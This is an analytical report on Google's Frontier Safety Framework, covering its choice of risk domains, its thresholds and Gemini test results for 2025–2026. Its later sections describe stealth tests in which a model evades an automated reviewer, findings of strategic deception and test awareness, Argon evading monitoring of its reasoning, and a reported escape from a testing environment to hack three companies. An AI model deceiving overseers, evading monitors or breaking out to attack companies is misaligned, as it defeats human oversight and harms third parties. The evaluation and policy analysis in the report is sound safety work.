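| 3.0 | Severe risks may be most likely here | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning R&D |
| 3.1 | Significant or severe risks may be most likely here | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning R&D and misalignment |

Google's list of risks has changed much more than its stated reason for the list. In May 2024 the list included autonomy but not persuasion, and by September 2025 it included persuasion but not autonomy. Google's research may have changed its view of both risks, or other considerations may have decided the matter, such as which safeguards a risk needs or the requirements of the EU Code of Practice. The stated reason is general enough to introduce either list, so it can't show which explanation is right.

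Google's description of the research hasn't advanced much either, going from "initial" in version 1.0 to "early" in version 3.1, almost two years later. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which applies the Framework to a model from November 2025, refers to "current research" and to severe risks from "current and future models". Five months later, version 3.1 again refers to early research and future models. Google may simply have kept an old sentence, but the difference matters because existing models that pose a risk need safeguards now, while a risk from future models mainly calls for tests and preparation.

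Studies of real cyber attacks, manipulation and novices in a laboratory have added evidence about individual domains, which makes it easier to judge how dangerous models are within each one. None of these studies compares the listed domains with the risks Google left out, so the public evidence for "most likely" is about as thin as it was in 2024. The Framework itself has mainly expanded its description of the process.

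In version 3.1 Google also extended the claim from severe risks to "significant or severe" ones. Many more things can do significant harm than severe harm, so a company that makes this change should expect to list more kinds of risk. Google's list gained only misalignment, which an exploratory section already covered. Google may have searched again at the lower level of harm and found nothing else, or it may have changed the wording to fit its new thresholds without repeating the search.

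Google gives a better argument for the merged domain. It writes that models good at AI research may, if Google manages them badly, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", and so make several other paths to severe harm more dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on a ranking of risks, and readers can assess its logic without seeing Google's data.

The list may also be right even though Google hasn't justified it. In 2024, thezvi complained that persuasion was missing, but later called the current four domains "a highly reasonable list" in a review of Google's October 2026 model.

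### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Forum's report is the nearest public substitute for the criteria Google hasn't published. Google was one of the Forum's six members when the report came out in June 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and Google refers readers to the Forum's technical reports in version 3.1. But the report surveys what the members do, and Google hasn't adopted it as a rule. It also isn't an independent check on the members, because the Forum is their own industry body.

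According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks that share four features:

- The model makes harm more likely or worse than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, for example injuring many people or causing tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- There is a credible path from the model to extreme harm.
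- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible once something triggers it, leaving developers too little time to react.

These criteria put less weight on likelihood than Google's claim does. Google refers to where severe risks are most likely, but the Forum asks only for a credible path and says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing a million people and another has a 20% chance of killing 2,000. The second is 20 times as likely, but the first has 25 times the expected death toll. A company that ranked dangers by likelihood alone might prioritize the wrong one. Google's phrase could mean likelihood weighted by severity, but Google doesn't say so.

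Neither Google nor the Forum has published a worked application of the criteria, so the conclusions in the illustration below are this report's own. The illustration compares a biological attack, which the CBRN domain covers, with mass surveillance by a government, which no domain covers.

A biological attack meets three of the criteria easily. An epidemic could kill a very large number of people, nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it, and experts can describe the steps an attacker would take. The case is weakest on how much a model would help the attacker, since novices in the 2025 laboratory trial got little benefit from AI.

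Of the four criteria, surveillance most clearly meets the one about how much a model adds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government wants to read every private message in a country where 50 million people each send 40 a day. If one official can read 2,000 messages a day, the job takes a million officials. If a model can read a message for a hundredth of a cent, it costs $200,000 a day. The harm could affect the whole population, and the path to it is credible because it needs no scientific breakthrough. A government would probably take years to build such a system, which weakens the case on velocity. But the Forum's velocity criterion also covers irreversible harm, and people may find it very hard to remove a government that can read all of its opponents' messages. Surveillance therefore arguably meets all four criteria.

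Surveillance may lack a domain for a reason outside the four criteria. The Forum observes that jurisdictions generally agree about the risks in these frameworks, whereas cultural factors might shape views of other AI risks. Almost every government wants to stop terrorists from using pathogens, but governments disagree about how closely they may watch their own citizens. That disagreement makes surveillance an awkward subject for a company that sells in many countries, although the danger is no smaller. Google may also address surveillance through policies outside the Framework.

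Harmful manipulation is on Google's list but does not clearly meet the fourth criterion. Google expects the harm to be slow, so the case for including it would have to depend on the harm being irreversible. In June 2025 the Forum saw consensus emerging on only three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes both misaligned models and automated AI research. Manipulation is the only one of Google's four current domains with no counterpart among those three.

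### A lower tier of thresholds

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. In an April 2026 addition to the post by Flynn and colleagues, Google says they should help it notice and evaluate "potential less extreme risks sooner". There is little other official commentary because, according to frontierrisk, this was the first update Google published without a press release.

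A TCL marks a danger that needs attention in itself, unlike an alert threshold, which signals that a model may soon reach a CCL. A model could stay at a TCL for years without getting any closer to a CCL, and Google would still have to assess the risk before releasing the model.

Google defines two TCLs, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. The table compares the first with the CBRN CCL.

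| | CBRN TCL | CBRN CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help from the model | People or groups with low to medium resources | The same |
| Harm | A material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Before external release | An internal body must accept the remaining risk | The same, with a safety case |
| Protection of the weights | Whatever Google judges adequate | Level 2+ recommended, but Google may judge other protection adequate |
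| Informing governments | No specific provision | Google aims to do so if there is a material, unmitigated risk to public safety |

As frontierrisk points out, the definitions differ only in the level of harm. ("Material risk" and "expected harm" are not quite the same idea, but Google doesn't explain the difference.) Google gives no figure for either level of harm, and only repeats in its glossary that TCLs concern "significant but not severe" harm.

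Published thresholds for severe harm differ widely. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The 2023 paper on extreme risks gave tens of thousands of deaths as an example of extreme harm. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by the first standard and might be only significant by the second. If the harm counted as severe, but not if it counted as significant, Google would have to write a safety case before releasing a model that made such attacks much easier.

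The framework doesn't set a lower limit for significant harm either. A model that could help someone make a crude chemical weapon might reach the TCL if an attack that injured ten people counted, but might be well below it if the minimum were a hundred deaths.

Google could define severe harm as, for example, more than 1,000 deaths without knowing how likely an attack on that scale is. It could reasonably decline to publish the probability of a severe attack, because nobody can yet quantify these risks well. The Forum notes that estimates in this field are mostly qualitative because developers lack the long records of failures that nuclear engineers can use.

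The distinction is also hard to test. A laboratory exercise can show whether a model helps people make a weapon, but not how many people the weapon would kill. Both levels concern attackers with the same resources, so Google probably separates them by scenario. For example, help with a poison that harms only those exposed to it might count towards the TCL, and help with a contagious pathogen towards the CCL. If so, the TCL makes the chemical and radiological parts of the CBRN domain more important, since such weapons rarely harm people far from the attack. Google hasn't published the scenarios, so outsiders can't check this.

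### No lower tier for cyber attack or manipulation

Google says it may add TCLs for other risks "as our threat modeling develops". This suggests unfinished work, but Google doesn't explain why it started with the two it chose. (The change log refers to CBRN TCLs in the plural, as Rijo noticed, but Google defines only one.)

Unfinished threat modelling poorly explains why cyber attack has no TCL, because Google has published more of its thinking about that domain than about CBRN. The threshold for attacks on weakly defended organisations, which Google dropped in September 2025, was also an obvious candidate. Google may not have brought it back as a TCL because current models may already be past it, so almost every new model would trigger the same review.

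The explanation works better for manipulation. Google still calls its manipulation CCL exploratory, and a company that is unsure where severe manipulation begins will struggle to define a milder level. However, Google gave misalignment a TCL even though its approach to misalignment was exploratory too.

The missing levels create a flaw in Google's rule for accepting risk. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches no TCL or CCL is acceptable because it shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to "significant or severe risk scenarios". That follows for CBRN, where Google has thresholds for both significant and severe harm, but not for cyber attack, where the only threshold is for severe harm. If a model helped criminals shut down the computers of one small clinic after another, the damage might be significant without reaching the cyber CCL, and the rule would treat the model as safe in this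 respect. Google's other safety practices might still catch the problem.

Google has not published a later version that adds the missing levels. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate TCL assessments for CBRN and loss of control, but none for cyber attack or manipulation.

### Criticism from a GovAI researcher

A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, wrote the frontierrisk review in a personal capacity. The review welcomes the TCLs and the stronger security, finds the risk management process easier to understand, and tentatively approves of Google's decision not to write a separate document for legal compliance. Its main objections are that the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm is unclear, the stealth TCL is vague, the governance section is thin, and Google promises little outside scrutiny.

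The author also writes that Google "could better justify the TCLs and CCLs it's chosen", but mentions this only once, among suggestions for further improvement, and doesn't develop it. The point deserves more attention, because a good justification would also help address some of the other objections. For example, if Google explained which attacks led it to add a lower CBRN level, readers could work out roughly what it means by significant harm.

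The objection about outside scrutiny also applies to the choice of domains. Google says it may involve external experts "as needed", but not when, in what role or with what information. It mentions them when describing how it analyses models that approach a threshold. When describing how it identifies risks, it mentions outside research but not outside people, who might be most useful there because colleagues who have worked together for years may overlook the same dangers. However, Flynn and colleagues credited collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government for the September 2025 update, so outsiders may have had more influence than the description of the process suggests. The author contrasts Google's wording with Anthropic's more specific promise to seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

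Google has not replied beneath the post, but its Gemini 4 Argon report partly meets two of the objections. The author had asked for more detail on how Google would assess and communicate the overall risk from its models. The report includes new overall assessments of automated AI research and loss of control. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google explained the fuller reporting by the need for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The report also has sections on independent external testing for all three misuse domains. It sets out threat models for every domain, but these describe how harm could happen within a domain, not why Google chose that domain over another.

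## What testing of Gemini models has shown about the domains, 2025 and 2026

By October 2026, Google's tests pointed to rising danger in cyber attack, biology and the ability to evade human oversight, but Google hadn't concluded that any model had definitely reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The table gives results for Google's most capable models and omits the Flash models released alongside them. "Alert" refers to the alert threshold, which is set below the CCL and prompts a closer look when a model reaches it.

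| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Below alert | Alert reached | Below alert | Below alert | May be approaching the CCL, for biology |
| Cyber | Alert reached | Alert reached | Alert reached | Alert reached | May be approaching the CCL |
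| Harmful manipulation | Not yet a domain | Not yet a domain | Below alert | Below alert | Not among the thresholds flagged |
| Machine learning R&D | No alert named | No alert named | Below alert | Below alert | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
| Misalignment | No alert named | No alert named | CCLs not reached | Below alert | May be approaching the TCL |

The entries for the first three models come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For the two Gemini 2.5 models, that report lists only the alert thresholds they had reached. The February results come from *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety summary for that model. The Argon entries come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and from passages that thezvi quotes from it.

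Google's wording for Argon is so cautious that it is unclear. Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the three levels, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. In November 2025, Google used a different phrase for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and said it would apply safeguards to any such model. "Approaching" is weaker, since it could describe every model that has passed an alert threshold. Google did add safeguards for Argon, so it evidently took the results seriously.

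### One cyber result, from score to judgement

Google based its cyber tests on its study of famous attacks, in which it also estimated how much of each phase of an attack AI could foreseeably automate. It chose four skills that attackers need: researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google and an outside partner then wrote 50 challenges, each built around a single difficult task. Twelve were "hard", at the level of an experienced professional.

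An experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the twelve challenges in early 2025. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. On two of the eleven, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, because Gemini 3 Pro had longer runs and extra tools, including web search.

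A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts. With only a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it would still have a 78% chance of solving the challenge at least once. The score therefore shows what the model can sometimes do, which is enough for an attacker who can retry in private but less useful to one whose failures would alert the victim.

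Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 cybersecurity challenges in the first set, which put it above the alert threshold. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 more that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of these from start to finish. Google's experts concluded that it hadn't reached the critical capability level (CCL), and the company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

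The score of zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't carry out a sophisticated attack alone, but a much weaker guide to when a later model could. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model's chance of success at each is *q*, independently of the others, so its chance of completing the attack is *q*⁴. The model's chance of completing the attack at least once in 75 attempts is about 11% if *q* is 20%, and about 99% if *q* is 50%. Moderate progress on each stage could therefore take a model from solving almost none of these challenges to solving almost all of them.

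The inference that Gemini 3 Pro is below the CCL because it can't complete an attack is also questionable. The CCL concerns help given to attackers, who can do part of the work themselves. A gang that already knows how to plan an attack might want a model only for the hard individual tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of those in the test. Google expects partial automation to make attacks cheaper. Its experts may have allowed for this, but the company published no estimate of how much cheaper Gemini 3 Pro would make an attack, though the challenges were supposed to help it estimate this. Outside testers gave some support to the judgement that the model is below the CCL, finding it faster than people at certain well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones.

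In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor but stayed between the alert threshold and the CCL. Its Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each problem, did considerably worse once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of that computing. This adjustment makes sense in a threat model based on the cost of attacks, although it would matter less to a wealthy attacker.

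By the autumn, Google was saying Argon could find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the company decided to give selected defenders a version without the cyber safeguards. The decision suggests that Google now thinks defenders, whom its 2024 rationale left out, can gain a good deal from this capability, at least if they get it first.

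### A biological alert that lapsed

For CBRN, Google drew up attack scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It estimated the harm from each, mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise, and warned that the estimates were highly uncertain. Multiple-choice questions were a first check, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to help much. Experts then asked open-ended questions. In the most realistic exercise, they worked through a scenario stage by stage, trying to get more from the model than the internet alone would give them.

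Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, but that it helped less-trained users little and sometimes hindered them. This fits the 2026 laboratory trial in which novices got little measurable benefit from AI. It also makes Google's move from classifying attackers by expertise to classifying them by resources look less wise, since expertise seems to affect how much a model helps.

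The alert threshold results are harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) appeared on 1 August. Google at first couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL, but later concluded that it hadn't. Three months after the card appeared, Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on biology questions about cloning and showed no significant change on a virology test. Yet Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold, which Deep Think had passed.

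Google explains the change of category by saying that version 3.0 of the Framework, published between the two models, is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be right, because a test of laboratory knowledge is only a rough guide to danger. But the newer model scored no worse on these tests, so the change must have come mainly from the new definition or from other evidence. Google gave no figures to show how much each contributed. Part of the other evidence was a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google reported no numbers from it.

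In November 2025, Google described Gemini 3 Pro's answers as accurate and "occasionally actionable". In February 2026, Google DeepMind described Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers as "highly accurate and actionable", but still not complete enough at critical stages. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL for biology.

Google DeepMind describes its alert thresholds as a "safety buffer" between one round of tests and the next. In biology, Gemini models went from below the alert threshold to possibly near the CCL in eight months. Whether the buffer worked depends partly on what Google learned from the Flash models in between.

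### Manipulation stayed flat

Google tested manipulation in settings where its experts judged severe harm to be "least remote". The phrase suggests that they thought severe harm was unlikely even there, although manipulation is on the framework's list of the most likely severe risks. In one kind of test, chatbots played users who had to make a decision, and Google counted how often Gemini used manipulative techniques on them. Google also ran a study of 610 people, similar to the larger experiments it published in 2026.

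Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide, but it was not significantly better at changing minds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with written material, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. If 30% of the people who read the material changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the figure to about 61%.

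Measured influence hardly changed across three models, while the number of hard cyber challenges solved nearly doubled between the first two. Gemini may already have reached the limit of how much a short conversation can influence a paid stranger. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference between models. Google said that the Gemini 3 Pro results came nowhere near the alert threshold but didn't say what the threshold was, so outsiders can't tell whether an odds ratio of 5 would have reached it or whether it would have taken 20.

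### Better than the reference solution, below the alert

Google has four threat models for machine learning R&D. Three of them match the reasons given in the Framework: misuse, sabotage by a misaligned model, and progress too fast to oversee. The fourth is that a large lead in automated research could destabilise relations between countries or concentrate economic power. The Framework's safeguards do little about that danger if the developer is the one gaining power.

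Google considered these threats too abstract and novel to quantify, so it set the thresholds by overall judgement. It measured progress towards them with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning problems that each take a person several hours. Google gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task and generally counted the best. A score of 1 matches a reference solution written by a human.

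Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27. On one task, the later model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Both models were still below the alert threshold, and Google described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially" below it.

A reasonable explanation is that the tasks are short and clearly scored, whereas researchers also have to choose questions and interpret ambiguous results, and that a single reference solution isn't the best that people can do. Google argued that a model is unlikely to speed up AI research much as long as its benchmark score stays low. An average above the human reference isn't obviously low, so by February 2026 the benchmark offered less reassurance than Google had intended.

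For Argon, Google also examined how far AI had automated research and development inside Google DeepMind. It found no significant acceleration overall, but some components were becoming automated, with people still involved. This evidence bears more directly on the acceleration threshold than RE-Bench does, but outsiders can't reproduce it. In related engineering work, Argon agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres, according to Help Net Security.

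### Stealth, awareness and the value of a low score

Google's misalignment tests are based on a 2025 argument by Phuong and colleagues. They considered three ways a misaligned model could do severe harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, and argued that each would require basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans.

In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but an automated reviewer occasionally checks its work. To score well, the model must work out when the reviewer is likely to notice. In one awareness test, a setting limits the length of the model's answers, and the model can finish its task only by finding and changing that setting.

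Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was no better at stealth and remained below the alert threshold. By October, Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

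That change weakens an argument Google had relied on. In November 2025, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. That argument would be much less convincing for Argon, so Google would need evidence about what the model is inclined to do or how well monitoring works. The Argon report has sections on both.

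A model that recognises a test could also behave differently in it, which affects every domain. In some of its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro identified its surroundings as artificial. Google looked for cases where it had deliberately done badly and found none. According to thezvi, awareness of being tested is much higher in Argon, and it is unclear how much this affects the results. Argon can also often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a reason to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence of inability than the same score would have been in 2024.

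### Were these the right domains?

Google's prediction that these capabilities would arrive looks good for cyber attack and biology. It chose both when its models still failed most difficult hacking challenges, and its newest model may be near the threshold in each. The results also suggest that Google was right to start with biology in 2024, since biology is the only part of the CBRN domain it flagged for Argon. (It may also have looked hardest there.)

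The scores show that Gemini models are gaining capabilities in these domains, but not that the severe harm Google predicted has occurred. As in 2024, the tests measure only what the model could contribute to an attack.

The low results for manipulation and AI research aren't evidence that Google chose those domains badly, because an early warning test is most useful before a capability arrives. A few years ago, every model would have looked safe on the hard cyber challenges. The manipulation results do raise doubt about whether Google's test would detect an increase in models' ability to manipulate people.

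Scores in the chosen domains are also little guide to the dangers outside them. Google's reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro give no separate result for self-proliferation, the ability that the old autonomy domain covered, so readers can't tell how much that ability has advanced.

### The intrusion reported in September 2026

According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Unlike a test score, the reported incident involved real companies.

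The capability involved belongs in the cyber attack domain, but the cyber CCL is about helping attackers carry out high-impact attacks. This account mentions no attacker directing the models, and a break-in does not amount to a high-impact attack. The closest match may be a threshold for automated attacks on organisations with weak security, which Google deleted in September 2025, though whether it applies depends on how well the three companies had protected themselves.

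Whether the event was misalignment depends on why the models did it. If they treated the companies as part of the exercise, it would be a mistake under Shah and colleagues' 2025 classification, since the models wouldn't have realised they were causing harm. If they recognised they had left the exercise and carried on, it would be misalignment. The event would count towards the TCL only if it showed both stealth and situational awareness, but a model can break into a company without hiding anything from its overseers.

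Restoring the old autonomy threshold wouldn't have covered the event, because the threshold required a model to sustain copies of itself, and a model can break into a company without doing that. The event does relate to the autonomy domain's broader subject, which was models that act flexibly by themselves.

This is probably best described as a loss of control made dangerous by skill at hacking. Google's version 3.1 has no misalignment CCL for a model that hacks well but isn't good enough at AI research, a gap that was left by the April 2026 merger and could have seemed theoretical before September.

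Another weakness is when the Framework's conditions apply. They cover release and high-risk internal use, but testers have to run the model earlier, sometimes with its safeguards off, to find out what it can do. A dangerous capability may therefore first appear before those conditions apply.

### What outsiders could check, and when

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. There was still none on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Detailed results followed in June. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, so for almost three months the public was using it without access to the most important finding about it. (The version that Google launched in March may have been less capable than later ones.)

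The delay for Argon was shorter and less serious. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 and by the next day was giving it first to a selected group of trusted cyber defenders. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

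Google DeepMind published only a summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a few sentences on each domain, and referred readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro for details. It wrote that cyber capabilities had increased but didn't say how many challenges the new model had solved. Readers therefore can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro completed any of the 13 simulated attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to complete, although Google had based its judgement on that result three months earlier. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's website still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

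Even that report left out information that an outsider would need to repeat Google's reasoning. It didn't give the alert thresholds, the CBRN scenarios or the names of the outside testers. Google has a good security reason to withhold the scenarios, but publishing the alert threshold for a persuasion study or for RE-Bench seems less likely to help an attacker.

The Argon report is 217 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. The blogger thezvi welcomed the length but often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and found the table of thresholds confusing. thezvi also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, in ways that always made Argon look better. The clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.
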